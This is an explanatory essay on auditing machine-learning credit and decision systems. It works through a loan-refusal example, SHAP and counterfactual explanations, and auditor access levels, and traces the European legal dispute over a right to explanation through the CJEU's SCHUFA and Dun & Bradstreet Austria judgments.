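# Regulatory audits of machine learning systems and the right to explanation: what auditors need that developers do not

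## How an auditor's questions about a machine learning system differ from a developer's

Machine learning models are computer programs that derive their rules from past examples instead of having a programmer write them. Banks use them to decide on loans, employers to sort job applications, and public agencies to check benefit claims. Regulators increasingly audit these systems while they are in use. An audit is a structured examination of a system against a stated standard by someone outside the team that built it. Researchers have produced many methods for explaining what a model does, mostly for the people who build models. Those methods may not serve an auditor, because the firm under examination could lose money or a court case over what the auditor learns.

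### The lender, the applicant and the people who check

For example, a lender might score every personal loan application with a model bought from a software firm. The software firm is the developer, the organisation that builds the system (called the "provider" in the European Union's AI Act). The lender is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system to make or support decisions. Anna, who wants €8,000 for a car, is the decision subject, the person a decision is about.

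Two kinds of outsider may examine the system. A regulator, such as a financial supervisor, has legal powers to do so without the lender's invitation. A hired auditor works under a contract with the lender, which usually sets the scope of the audit. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call the hired auditor "external" and the regulator "third-party", a label they also apply to journalists and non-profits. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, call all of them "external", so "regulator" and "hired auditor" are clearer terms.

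The software firm's engineers want to find the applicants for whom the model predicts badly so they can improve it. The lender wants fewer defaults and no legal trouble. Anna wants to know why she did not get the loan and whether she can do anything about it. The regulator wants to know whether the lender has broken a rule, and cares about Anna mostly as one case among thousands. The hired auditor has the narrower job of saying whether the system meets the standard named in the contract.

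*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) develops the same idea into six roles, using a loan application as one of its scenarios. Creators own or build the system. Operators, such as the clerk who types in Anna's details, supply inputs and receive outputs. Executors make the decision. In a bank, these are the senior staff who set the lending rules, since the clerk only passes on the result. Decision subjects, such as Anna, are affected by the decision. Data subjects are the earlier borrowers whose records trained the model, often without their knowledge. Examiners test, audit or investigate the system. Tomsett and colleagues based the scheme on discussion among themselves rather than fieldwork, and called it a first draft, but it is still useful for identifying conflicts between roles. For instance, Anna would like to know how to get a better score, while the lender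 may worry that an applicant who knows will game the system. *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (Kuiper, van den Berg and colleagues, 2021) describes a Dutch bank that withheld the workings of a mortgage model even from the staff who used it, to prevent gaming.

### One refusal and its explanations

Suppose the lender's model consists of three small decision trees, each a rule that the software firm's program fitted to past repayment records. Every applicant starts with 620 points, and the trees add or subtract:

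- An income under €32,000 together with a missed payment in the past two years costs 45 points. Everyone else gains 15.
- Debt repayments above 30% of income cost 20 points. Lower repayments bring 10.
- Less than a year in the current job costs 15 points. A longer time brings 5.

Anna earns €30,000, missed one payment last year, spends 25% of her income on debts and has held her job for three years. Her score is 620 − 45 + 10 + 5 = 590. The lender has set its approval threshold at 600, so it refuses her. If the threshold were 580, she would get the loan with the same model, which is one reason an auditor who looks only at the model can miss part of the decision.

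Three rules are easy to follow, but a working model of this type may sum hundreds of trees over dozens of inputs, which is too much for anyone to read through. Developers then turn to a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of the model's output that a separate method produces afterwards.

A common form of explanation is the feature attribution, which gives each input a number for how much it contributed to one output. The two best-known methods are LIME, which is based on how the model behaves close to the case in question, and SHAP, which uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the inputs are the players and the model's score is the winnings. Applying the rule to Anna means choosing a reference applicant, swapping in Anna's values one at a time in every possible order, and averaging each value's effect on the score across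 those orders.

| Input | Anna | Reference applicant | Points attributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | €30,000 | €40,000 | −30 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0 | −30 |
| Share of income spent on debts | 25% | 35% | +30 |
| Years in job | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Score | 590 | 620 | −30 |

In a letter this would read: "Your income and your missed payment each lowered your score by 30 points, and your low debts raised it by 30." The arithmetic is right, but the model penalises only the combination of low income and a missed payment, and the method has split that 60-point penalty equally between the two. A clean payment record would have raised Anna's score by 60 points and got her the loan, though a reader of the letter might suppose it would have added only 30. The figures would also change with a different reference applicant, which is one of several sources of ambiguity in such explanations.

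A counterfactual explanation states what change in the inputs would have changed the decision. For an input *x*, a decision rule *f* and a measure of distance *d*, the method searches for the point *c* that minimises *d(x, c)* and for which *f(c)* differs from *f(x)*. For Anna, who was refused a loan, it might yield: "Had your income been €2,000 higher, you would have received the loan." She would also have received it if she had not missed a payment. Which change counts as smaller depends on how somebody chose to weigh euros against missed payments in *d*.

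Anna could use such an explanation in two ways. If the missed payment was the bank's bookkeeping error, she could challenge the refusal and have the lender reverse it, a possibility known as contestability. Or she could accept the refusal as correct and look for recourse, the steps that would get her a better decision next time. For either purpose, the explanation has to be faithful, meaning that it matches what the model computes. If the lender wrongly blamed her time in the job, she would try to fix something that had not lowered her score. A right to explanation is a decision subject's legal entitlement to learn how an automated decision was made. European law now grants this right for some decisions, after years in which lawyers disagreed on whether it did.

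The lender could avoid the second method by using an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow from inputs to output. A scorecard is the classic example. It might start everyone at 520, add 2 points for each €1,000 of income, subtract 30 for each missed payment, and add 10 for each year in the job up to three. Anna gets 520 + 60 − 30 + 30 = 580. She can check that on paper and see that €10,000 more in income would take her to 600. Some lenders still use similar models. One of the Dutch banks that Kuiper and colleagues visited assessed mortgages with a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of about ten variables into a probability.

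### What the auditor gets to see

How far an auditor can check any of this depends on access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual definitions. With black-box access, the regulator can only submit made-up loan applications and read the results. White-box access lets the regulator inspect and run the model's internals, which are trees in the lender's case and numerical weights in a neural network. Grey-box access covers many levels in between, such as seeing the raw score behind a yes or no. Outside-the-box access covers information around the model, such as training data, code, documents, logs and the results of the firm's own tests. An auditor can have one kind without another. For example, a regulator might have the software firm's complete records of how it built the model but be unable to run a single application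 through it. There is also disagreement about what each kind of access makes possible.

### Cooperative and adversarial settings

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between cooperative and adversarial settings. In a cooperative setting, everyone involved wants the system to work better. An engineer debugging a model is in this position, and so, to a degree, is a company developing a skin cancer detector with the doctors who will use it. In an adversarial setting, the party giving the explanation and the party receiving it have opposing interests. The paper's example is the loan refusal. The lender expects that Anna may use whatever she learns to argue that the refusal was discriminatory, so it benefits from an explanation she cannot contest, even if another would reveal more.

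Anna's two counterfactuals are both true, so a lender can choose between them in its own interest without lying. An engineer would look at both. A lender that must send only one might prefer the missed payment, which sounds like Anna's own fault, to the income cut-off, which could prompt questions about part-time workers and therefore about women.

The two settings are harder to separate than their labels suggest. Bordt and colleagues treat developer and deployer as a single "creator" because their interests typically align. If a lender bought its model from a software firm, however, their interests may diverge once a regulator finds a fault, because each would like the other to be responsible. Bordt and colleagues also observe that someone who expects to keep exchanging information has a reason to be accurate, because a false explanation reduces trust later. Anna will probably ask only once,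 but a supervisor comes back, and the Dutch banks and supervisors whom Kuiper and colleagues brought together even proposed talking more while new models were still in development. A supervised bank therefore has more reason to be honest with its supervisor than with Anna, though hardly enough for the supervisor to take its word when a fine is possible.

### Whom explanations have served

In the early years of explanation methods, firms used them overwhelmingly in the cooperative setting. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) interviewed roughly fifty people from about thirty organisations, in what they believed was the first study of how organisations used explanations of individual predictions. About thirty of the interviewees had experience of explanation methods in use. The most common readers of the explanations were machine learning engineers,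 who wanted to debug a model or check it before launch, followed by in-house experts such as loan officers and content moderators. The people affected by the decisions seldom saw an explanation. Interviewees said this was because an expert had to vet the explanations first, some took too long to compute, and some might leak private data.

One organisation in the study worked with financial institutions on credit risk. After data scientists trained a model, risk analysts reviewed its Shapley values before launch to make sure that it relied on the features a human would use for the same task. Customer support staff could in principle share these figures with applicants, for example by saying that 55% of a decision was due to the applicant's age, but applicants did not yet see them. The analysts' check is a sensible way to catch bugs, but it is much less effective against a bias that the analysts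 share. An auditor looking for discrimination would want to know much more about a credit model that relies on age.

Bhatt and colleagues also report on audits inside financial firms, where regulation required internal risk and legal teams to review every deployed machine learning model. One standard for these reviews was SR 11-7, the US Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on managing model risk, which says a firm should evaluate whether a model is conceptually sound, monitor it in use, and compare its predictions with what happened. Data scientists thought explanations could help with the soundness check. Financial firms also wanted sensitivity analysis, in which a reviewer changes an input slightly and checks whether the output jumps. Anna's model would fail that test, because raising income from €31,999 to €32,000 changes its output by 60 points for someone with a missed payment. However,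 the data scientists interviewed were on teams that did not yet use explanation tools, so their remarks describe what people hoped explanations would do for an audit.

The pattern seems to have lasted. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with direct experience of explanation methods. More than half (52.9%) named debugging as a goal, while three people (8.8%) named compliance with regulations. Almost a quarter had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. The sample is small, and *Position* acknowledges that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to respond. It also argues that an explanation for a regulatory audit should above all be robust, while one for interactive debugging should be quick to compute.

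Supervisors ask for much more than an account of the model. Kuiper and colleagues asked two Dutch supervisory authorities and three banks about ten types of information, including the reasons for a particular outcome, the training data, the design process, the handling of feedback and the people accountable. The supervisors called all ten relevant in every case they discussed. On consumer credit, one bank agreed with them completely, but another thought a supervisor didn't need four of the ten, including the reasons for a particular outcome and the system's accuracy. The study had only 21 interviewees, some of whom may have known the law less well than the supervisors did, so it is impossible to tell how common that view is. But the banks tended to take explanation to mean an account of the model alone, while the supervisors also included the organisation around it.

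### What the auditor needs besides an explanation

Verma and colleagues define auditability as a system's capacity to be independently assessed against set standards, whether or not anyone can explain its model. A careful developer will already have some of what this requires, because it is ordinary good practice. However, an auditor has to be shown evidence where a developer can rely on its own knowledge of the system.

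The regulator first needs proof that the model under audit is the one that scored Anna. The software firm's engineers know which version is running because they deployed it, but a lender could show the regulator a different version from the one it uses on customers. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) sets out a protocol meant to prevent this. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) takes a lender's credit scores as a test case and proposes a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique that convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The lender files a digital fingerprint of the approved model, and an accepted proof then shows that a score came from the model with that fingerprint, without revealing the model itself.

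Other people must also be able to reproduce the results. The regulator's statistician and the lender's own expert should both get 590 when they run Anna's stored application. Explanations are harder to reproduce than scores. LIME, for example, relies on random sampling, so its figures can change from one run to the next. Tomsett and colleagues hold that an explanation regenerated for an examiner should be identical to the original.

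An auditor also needs to ask about the whole population of applicants. Suppose that last year the lender approved 70% of men and 61% of women. Neither Anna's attribution nor a set of attributions chosen by the lender would reveal that difference. *ZK-SR117* (2026) shows what population-wide evidence might look like when the model and the customers' data must stay secret. The design splits 32,768 real US mortgage applications into 32 batches and proves the difference in approval rates between groups for each batch. The combined figure came within 0.0029 of the true one. The paper also proposes, but has not yet evaluated, a way of drawing the samples that would stop a bank from offering only its most flattering cases.

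Computing such a gap requires knowing which group each applicant belongs to. The software firm can make its model more accurate without knowing applicants' ethnicity, and the lender may never have asked for it. Cen and Alur describe this problem under New York City's Local Law 144, which requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. The city's rules bar auditors from using inferred or imputed data, so a candidate who did not state a race or sex is left out of the corresponding calculation. An employer with records on many people can therefore still have too few usable ones for a statistically significant result. If a tenth of our lender's 40,000 applicants had stated their ethnicity, the auditor would have only 4,000 to work with, and would need to consider whether they differed from the applicants who had not.

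Old versions of a model matter more to an auditor than to a developer. Suppose Anna complains in November about a refusal in March, and the software firm has retrained the model twice since then. Its engineers are thinking about the next version, but the auditor needs the March model, the March threshold and Anna's inputs at the time. Tomsett and colleagues point out that a forensic examiner who tests "what if" cases needs the system to respond as it would have done at the time, and that this could be very costly for models that update continuously. Record-keeping looks poor. Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, studied 85 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and found that developers did not routinely log fairness measures or SHAP values. Supervised banks may well keep better records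 than public code projects do. But Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, heard in interviews with 35 audit practitioners that companies often left out model versions and the origin of their data, or disclosed them only in part.

An auditor, unlike a developer, needs to be independent of the firm that built the system. An auditor whom the lender selects, briefs and pays has an obvious reason to be agreeable, and one civil society auditor told Ojewale and colleagues that the auditors who get access are usually those "willing to say nice things" about the technology. Practitioners in the same study worried about having to declare the purpose of a test before they could get data, since the firm could then prepare for it. Internal audits have the best access but the least credibility with outsiders, partly, as Verma and colleagues note, because firms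 rarely share the results. A regulator does not depend on the lender for contracts, but it still gets most of its evidence from the lender.

That evidence may have to stand up in court. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) borrows from financial auditing the requirement that the auditor judge whether the evidence is appropriate and sufficient, whether it contains material misstatements, and whether the firm is trying to game the process. Cen and Alur suggest treating an audit as a statistical hypothesis test. The starting assumption, for example that the lender treats men and women alike, works like a legal presumption, and the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to overturn it. Suppose the gap of 70% to 61% came from 100 men and 100 women. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 18 times in 100, and the lender's lawyers would point this out.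 With 10,000 of each, chance would no longer be a serious explanation. An engineer who saw the smaller sample would be right to start looking for the cause, but a regulator could not fine anyone based on it.

There are four main positions on how to meet these needs. Some people argue that firms owe an explanation to the people they make decisions about. Others would allow only interpretable models where the stakes are high. A third group wants regulators to test the decisions directly, without relying on explanations, and a fourth insists on access to the model, its data and its records. They disagree about what the law already grants, whether anyone can trust an explanation from a party with something to lose, whether explanations reveal wrong or discriminatory decisions, and how much an auditor can establish from the outside.

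## The dispute over whether European law grants a right to explanation

People who argue that firms owe Anna an explanation say she can't make much use of her right to contest a decision if she has to guess the reasons for it. Suppose the missed payment on her record is the bank's bookkeeping error. She may be the only person who can prove it, because she has the receipt. The lender's engineers would find nothing wrong, since the model works correctly on a false record, and a regulator comparing approval rates across 40,000 applicants would not notice one bad entry. But Anna has no reason to look for the receipt until somebody tells her that a missed payment counted against her.

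In *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (2017), Selbst and Powles call this the instrumental value of an explanation. They also recognise an intrinsic value, since people want some control over their lives. But they would base the legal right on the instrumental value, because a court can check whether an explanation enabled Anna to challenge a refusal. An appeal to her autonomy is vague and may lose to a concrete interest such as trade secrecy.

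Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, draws on the philosophy of explanation to object that the usual reasons for wanting an explanation call for something difficult, perhaps impossible, to extract from an automated system. For example, Anna might want to know why a missed payment makes her a bad risk, but the model contains only a correlation between missed payments and defaults. The objection is weaker in the case of the receipt, where she only needs to know which entry in her record lowered her score, and the lender can find that out.

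### The texts

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, has applied since May 2018. It places duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, which could be Anna's lender or a credit agency. The people with rights are "data subjects", meaning anyone whose data the controller handles, so the term covers Anna as well as the earlier borrowers whose records trained the model. Lawyers have looked for a right to explanation in these provisions:

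| Provision | When it applies | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14 | When the controller collects data from the person (13) or obtains it elsewhere (14) | A duty to tell the person that automated decision-making exists, with "meaningful information about the logic involved", its significance and its envisaged consequences |
| Article 15 | Whenever the person asks | A right to the same information, in the same words |
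| Article 22(1) and (2) | When a decision rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects | A right not to be subject to the decision, unless a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented |
| Article 22(3) | When the controller relies on the contract or consent exception | A right at least to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision |
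| Recital 71 | As a guide to interpretation, without binding force | The same safeguards, plus a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment" |

The GDPR mentions an explanation of an automated decision only in Recital 71, one of the numbered paragraphs at the start of the law that give its reasons. Most of the dispute arose from this placement.

People are clearly entitled to information about the logic only for decisions that Article 22 covers. Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, which fits Anna's case if nobody at the lender looked at her file. If a loan officer did look, the lender could argue that the decision was not "solely" automated. The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of Europe's data protection authorities, tried to limit that argument by stating in its 2017 draft guidelines that a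 token gesture would not count as human involvement and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

### The argument from 2016 to 2019

Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, told computer scientists that the new law would "effectively create" a right to have an algorithmic decision explained. They spent little time on the legal argument. Selbst and Powles later pointed out that the first version of the paper relied on Recital 71, while a revised version cited Articles 13 and 14 instead.

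Goodman and Flaxman were clearer about what an explanation should achieve. At a minimum, they thought, it should show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions, so that someone could say which features matter most and whether the model is less likely to recommend loans to minority applicants. Whether the model disfavours minorities is a question for an auditor. Anna might like to know the answer, but she would not learn from it why the lender refused her.

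*Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, 2017), the best-known reply, came a year later and began by sorting explanations by content and timing. An explanation can describe how a system works in general or give the reasons for one decision, and the controller can offer it before or after the decision. Before Anna applies, the lender can give her only general information, for instance that it considers income, missed payments, debts and time in the current job, and that a low score may lead to a refusal. After the refusal, it could also tell her that she scored 590 and that her income and the missed payment together lowered her score by 45 points. People who spoke of a right to explanation usually meant the reasons for a decision about one person, given afterwards.

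Wachter and colleagues could not find a binding basis for a right to explanation. Article 22(3) does not mention an explanation. Recital 71 does, but the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretation of EU law is final, had held in an earlier case that recitals can help interpret a rule but are not rules themselves. The drafting history suggested that lawmakers had left the right out on purpose. In 2013 the European Parliament proposed writing a right to an explanation into what became Article 22. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, preferred to put it in a recital, and the final text followed the Council.

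Wachter and colleagues also rejected Articles 13 and 14 as a basis, because the controller must provide the information those articles require before there is any decision to explain. Article 15 was harder to dismiss, since Anna can use it after a refusal. They argued that the same words should have the same meaning in all three articles, and that "envisaged consequences" refers to the future. They added that most member states had interpreted a similar right in the GDPR's predecessor, a 1995 directive, as covering only how a system works in general. They concluded that the GDPR gave people a limited "right to be informed". They accepted that the wording of Article 15 alone did not settle the matter, and that courts might read a right to explanation into the safeguards of Article 22.

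The drafting history is good evidence about Article 22, where Parliament wanted to put the right, but weaker evidence about Article 15. Lawmakers could have declined to add an explanation to Article 22's list of safeguards and still have expected the "meaningful information" required by Article 15 to include some account of the decision.

Selbst and Powles centred their reply on Articles 13, 14 and 15. They argued that a right to meaningful information about the logic of a decision is a right to explanation, whatever it is called. The information must be meaningful to the person who receives it, who probably has no technical training, and good enough for her to use her other rights. For instance, she should understand a refusal well enough to judge whether she has a discrimination claim. Beyond that, they wanted the law to stay flexible, because prescribing one form of explanation might exclude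 useful models that firms could explain in another way. They found some support in the translations. The German word suggests informative content, while the French and Dutch texts ask for "useful" information.

Selbst and Powles also attacked the distinction between explaining a system and explaining its decisions. A trained model generally gives the same output for the same input, so somebody who has a complete description of the model and Anna's data can work out her result. The lender's three trees, for example, give 590 to anyone who does the sum. But nobody in the debate expected firms to disclose a complete description, and an incomplete one can easily fail to explain an individual decision. If the lender tells Anna that it looks at income, missed payments, debts and time in the job, she learns something about the system but almost nothing about why it refused her. So the distinction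 still holds for the partial explanations that people actually receive. Selbst and Powles reply that a bare list of features is hardly an explanation and might not count as "meaningful".

They also objected to the opposing paper's title, "Why a Right to Explanation … Does Not Exist". They predicted that the first company sued over these provisions would cite the paper, even though its authors accepted a limited right to learn how a system works.

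Both sides could cite guidance from the data protection authorities. According to the Working Party's 2017 draft, people can challenge a decision only if they "fully understand how it has been made and on what basis". Under the revised guidelines of February 2018, Article 15 entitles people to learn the expected consequences of the processing, but not to receive an explanation of "a particular decision".

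In *The Right to Explanation, Explained*, Kaminski (2019) read the GDPR's articles together with its recitals and the authorities' guidelines, and sided with those who saw a right to explanation in the regulation. But she thought the dispute had obscured the GDPR's broader regime of algorithmic accountability, of which the individual's right to an explanation is one part.

Others doubted that the right was worth the effort. Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, continued an argument from their 2017 article "Slave to the Algorithm?", whose subtitle calls a right to an explanation "Probably Not the Remedy You Are Looking For". They feared that pursuing such a right would distract from better remedies. Most people have neither the time nor the expertise to act on an explanation, and the GDPR also contains duties that do not require individuals to act, such as assessing the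 risks of some kinds of processing in advance. Even a perfect explanation of Anna's refusal would not reveal the gap between the lender's approval rates for men and women, and she could not correct the gap if she knew about it. For an auditor this is probably the most important criticism in the debate, and it does not depend on who was right about Article 15.

### Counterfactuals as a way around the dispute

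Wachter and Mittelstadt, two of the three scholars who had denied that European law grants a right to explanation, soon proposed a way to give people explanations anyway. With Russell, they suggested in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) that firms tell people what would have changed a decision, such as the income at which an applicant would have received the loan.

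Wachter and colleagues argued that a person may want an explanation in order to understand a decision, contest it, or get a different result next time, and that none of these requires a description of the model's internal logic. Engineers and lawyers had mostly assumed that explaining a decision meant describing what happens inside the model, which may contain millions of interacting variables. A counterfactual describes only how the result depends on facts about the person. Wachter and colleagues recommended giving several counterfactuals, because the smallest change is not always the most useful one. A person who cannot raise her income, for example, would want to hear about her other options.

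The proposal by Wachter and colleagues went further than the GDPR, which in their view offered little support for any of the three aims. Firms would provide counterfactuals for both favourable and unfavourable decisions, whether or not a human had taken part. In return, they would not have to reveal their code, their weights or other customers' data. Wachter and colleagues presented this as a way to give people reasons while protecting firms' trade secrets.

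Counterfactuals also help auditors because a regulator with only black-box access can check whether one is true. It can resubmit Anna's application with an income of €32,000 and see whether the model approves it. However, this test does not reveal what the lender left out. If Anna's letter mentions only the missed payment, the statement passes, and the regulator won't find the income cut-off unless it also varies her income. Nor does the test show whether such statements help people contest decisions in practice.

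### SCHUFA: when a score is already a decision

National courts had to apply the disputed provisions before the CJEU had interpreted them. In March 2021 the District Court of Amsterdam required the ride-hailing company Ola to explain the logic behind an automated decision (Mostowy, 2022). The court relied on Article 15 read in the light of Article 22, but its judgment could not settle the question for the rest of Europe.

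The first major case at the CJEU was about who makes a decision. SCHUFA, a German company, sells lenders scores estimating how likely people are to repay. A lender turned down a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her access to her data and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors in the calculation and their weights as a trade secret. It also said it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She went to court in Wiesbaden, and the judges asked the CJEU whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22.

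The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) held that a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 applies only to decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically, but it was less obvious that a score is a decision at all, as a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out. The Court interpreted "decision" broadly and relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

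The Court ruled this way mainly to avoid a gap in legal protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to tell OQ about the logic behind her score, because it would not have made a decision. The bank might have to tell her, but it generally would not have the information. Each could then refer her to the other, and she would not get an explanation.

The CJEU also held that Article 22 prohibits automated decisions in principle, even if nobody complains. Some lawyers had read the "right not to be subject" to such decisions as a right to object, which would protect only people who used it. A credit agency whose scores count as decisions therefore needs one of the exceptions in Article 22(2) and must provide the safeguards that go with it. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the German court still had to establish whether the score had played a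 determining role in the decision to refuse OQ a loan, whether an exception applied, and whether SCHUFA met the remaining conditions.

Whether a score is a decision depends on what the agency's customers do with it, so much of the evidence an auditor needs is in the customers' files. If a bank refused 970 of the 1,000 applicants whose scores fell below its threshold, the score effectively determined the outcome. If loan officers had read the files and approved 300 of those applicants, the agency would have a much stronger argument that the score was not itself a decision. An auditor who examined only the agency's model could not distinguish these cases. Similarly, an agency that calculated Anna's score of 590 could explain that number, but only the lender could tell her that it required 600.

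### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what the person can ask for

In the second case, a mobile operator in Austria refused to conclude or extend a €10-a-month contract with a woman known as CK, because Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had assessed her credit automatically and concluded that she could not afford it. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic involved in the assessment. D&B challenged the order and invoked its trade secrets.

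In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that D&B had broken the GDPR. The company had told CK little except that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The judgment became final, but D&B provided nothing further, and the City of Vienna, the enforcing authority, decided that the company had already done enough. CK then sued to have the judgment enforced. The Vienna Administrative Court had to work out what D&B must hand over, and appointed an expert.

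The expert's list included the personal data that D&B had used, the mathematical formula behind the score, the value assigned to CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted D&B to list scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check all this.

The wish to check was reasonable. The Vienna court saw clear indications that D&B's information did not match the facts. The score D&B disclosed to CK showed very good credit, yet the assessment behind the refusal had found her unable to pay €10 a month. This is a plain case of an unfaithful explanation, but it was discovered because the explanation contradicted the outcome. If D&B had sent her a low score with plausible but false reasons, she would have had no obvious cause for suspicion.

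In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, the CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the automated mechanism works and the result it produced for them. The controller must give a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data.

The CJEU first compared the language versions of "meaningful", as Selbst and Powles had done. Some versions stress that the information should be useful or relevant, others that it should be important or easy to understand, and the Court decided that these meanings complement each other. It then considered why people need the information, which is chiefly to express their view of an automated decision and contest it under Article 22(3). They cannot do that properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. Here the Court cited Recital 71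 to interpret Article 15.

D&B could not meet this duty by sending CK the algorithm. According to the CJEU, neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to be an explanation. If Anna's lender used a model with hundreds of decision trees, sending her all of them would not help her find her receipt. But a model's complexity does not excuse the controller from giving an explanation. Selbst and Powles had concluded in 2017 that if the law requires something a technology cannot provide, firms cannot lawfully use that technology.

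The Court suggested that the Vienna judges could find an explanation sufficient if D&B told CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. That is very close to a counterfactual explanation, although the Court did not use the term. The suggestion was made to a national court about one kind of profiling, so a firm that provides a single counterfactual cannot be sure that it has done enough.

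Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU ruled that a member state cannot decide such conflicts in advance, but it did not give CK an automatic right to see the secrets either. A controller that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court, rather than the controller, then weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much of the information, if any, the person may see.

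The CJEU does not decide the underlying dispute, so the case went back to Vienna. The CJEU's interpretation binds other national courts that face a similar issue, according to its press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

### Which reading prevailed, and what remains open

The Court's position on the central question is close to that of Selbst and Powles. The right comes from Article 15, it extends to an individual result after the fact, and its content depends on what the person needs in order to contest the decision. Goodman and Flaxman were correct that a right existed, though they offered little argument for it. The Court's position contradicts the claim by Wachter and colleagues that Article 15 covers only the general working of a system.

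The Court still agreed with the sceptics on some points. It did not treat Recital 71 as a rule in its own right, and it accepted that people cannot automatically expect to receive the full algorithm. Its remark on varying the data also resembles a proposal that Wachter and Mittelstadt had made with Russell.

The right is also as narrow as its skeptics said it would be, because it covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. Neither case required a ruling on how much human involvement takes a decision out of that category. A bank whose loan officers spend thirty seconds on each file will say that people make its decisions. To show otherwise, an auditor would need records of how often the officers depart from the automated score. Article 86 of the AI Act adds a separate right that can apply where a human takes part, but only for certain high-risk systems.

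How much detail an explanation must give is also unsettled. The CJEU did not say which items on the Vienna expert's list CK should get. It held that a formula alone is not enough, but did not say whether a person who can read one, or who has hired someone who can, may demand it in addition to a plain explanation. It also gave authorities little guidance on weighing trade secrets against disclosure, beyond telling them to act proportionately and case by case, so two authorities could reasonably require different disclosures for the same scoring model.

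The hardest remaining question is how anyone can know that an explanation is true. The Vienna court had asked whether CK must receive enough information to check that the decision really rested on the grounds given. The CJEU replied that D&B must explain what it actually did, including why the disclosed score differed from the one behind the refusal. This requires D&B to be truthful but gives CK no way to test whether it has complied. If the test requires other people's scores or a protected formula, that material goes to an authority or a judge, who must check it for her. The Vienna judges needed an expert just to say what D&B should disclose. An authority comparing a firm's explanation with a secret model will need at least as much expertise, as well as the ability to run the model.

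## What the law now requires an explanation to contain

After the CJEU's 2025 judgment, a European lender that refuses applicants automatically can hardly deny that it owes them an explanation under the GDPR. Other laws might also apply to Anna, depending on where she lives and, in some places, on whether a loan officer opened her file before the lender refused her.

| Rule | Applies from | Who must explain | What triggers the duty | What the explanation must contain |
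|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | 20 November 2026 | The creditor | The credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, and the consumer asks | The assessment, the logic and risks of the processing, and its significance and effects on the decision |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Formally 2 August 2026, in practice probably later | The deployer | A decision based on a high-risk system's output has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to health, safety or fundamental rights | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |
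| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | The 1970s | The creditor | Any refusal of credit, by a person or a machine | The specific principal reasons |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | February 2026 | The controller | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision, with ways to comment, reach a human and contest it |
| California privacy regulations | 1 January 2027 | The business | Technology replaces human judgement in a significant decision, and the consumer asks | The purpose, the logic, the outcome and how the business used the output |

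In Anna's case, all five duties would fall on the lender, which would have to explain a model that the software firm built. The software firm would owe her nothing directly. Article 13 of the AI Act will require developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret, but for credit models this requirement applies only from December 2027. Until then, how much the lender can tell her depends largely on its contract with the software firm.

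What triggers the duty to explain matters as much as what the explanation must contain. Suppose a loan officer glances at Anna's file and confirms the refusal. This changes nothing in the US or under the Consumer Credit Directive, where it is enough that the assessment "involves" automated processing. In the UK, the lender could argue that a human took part, and Anna would have to reply that the involvement was not meaningful. California's regulations are more exact. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

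### When Article 86 applies

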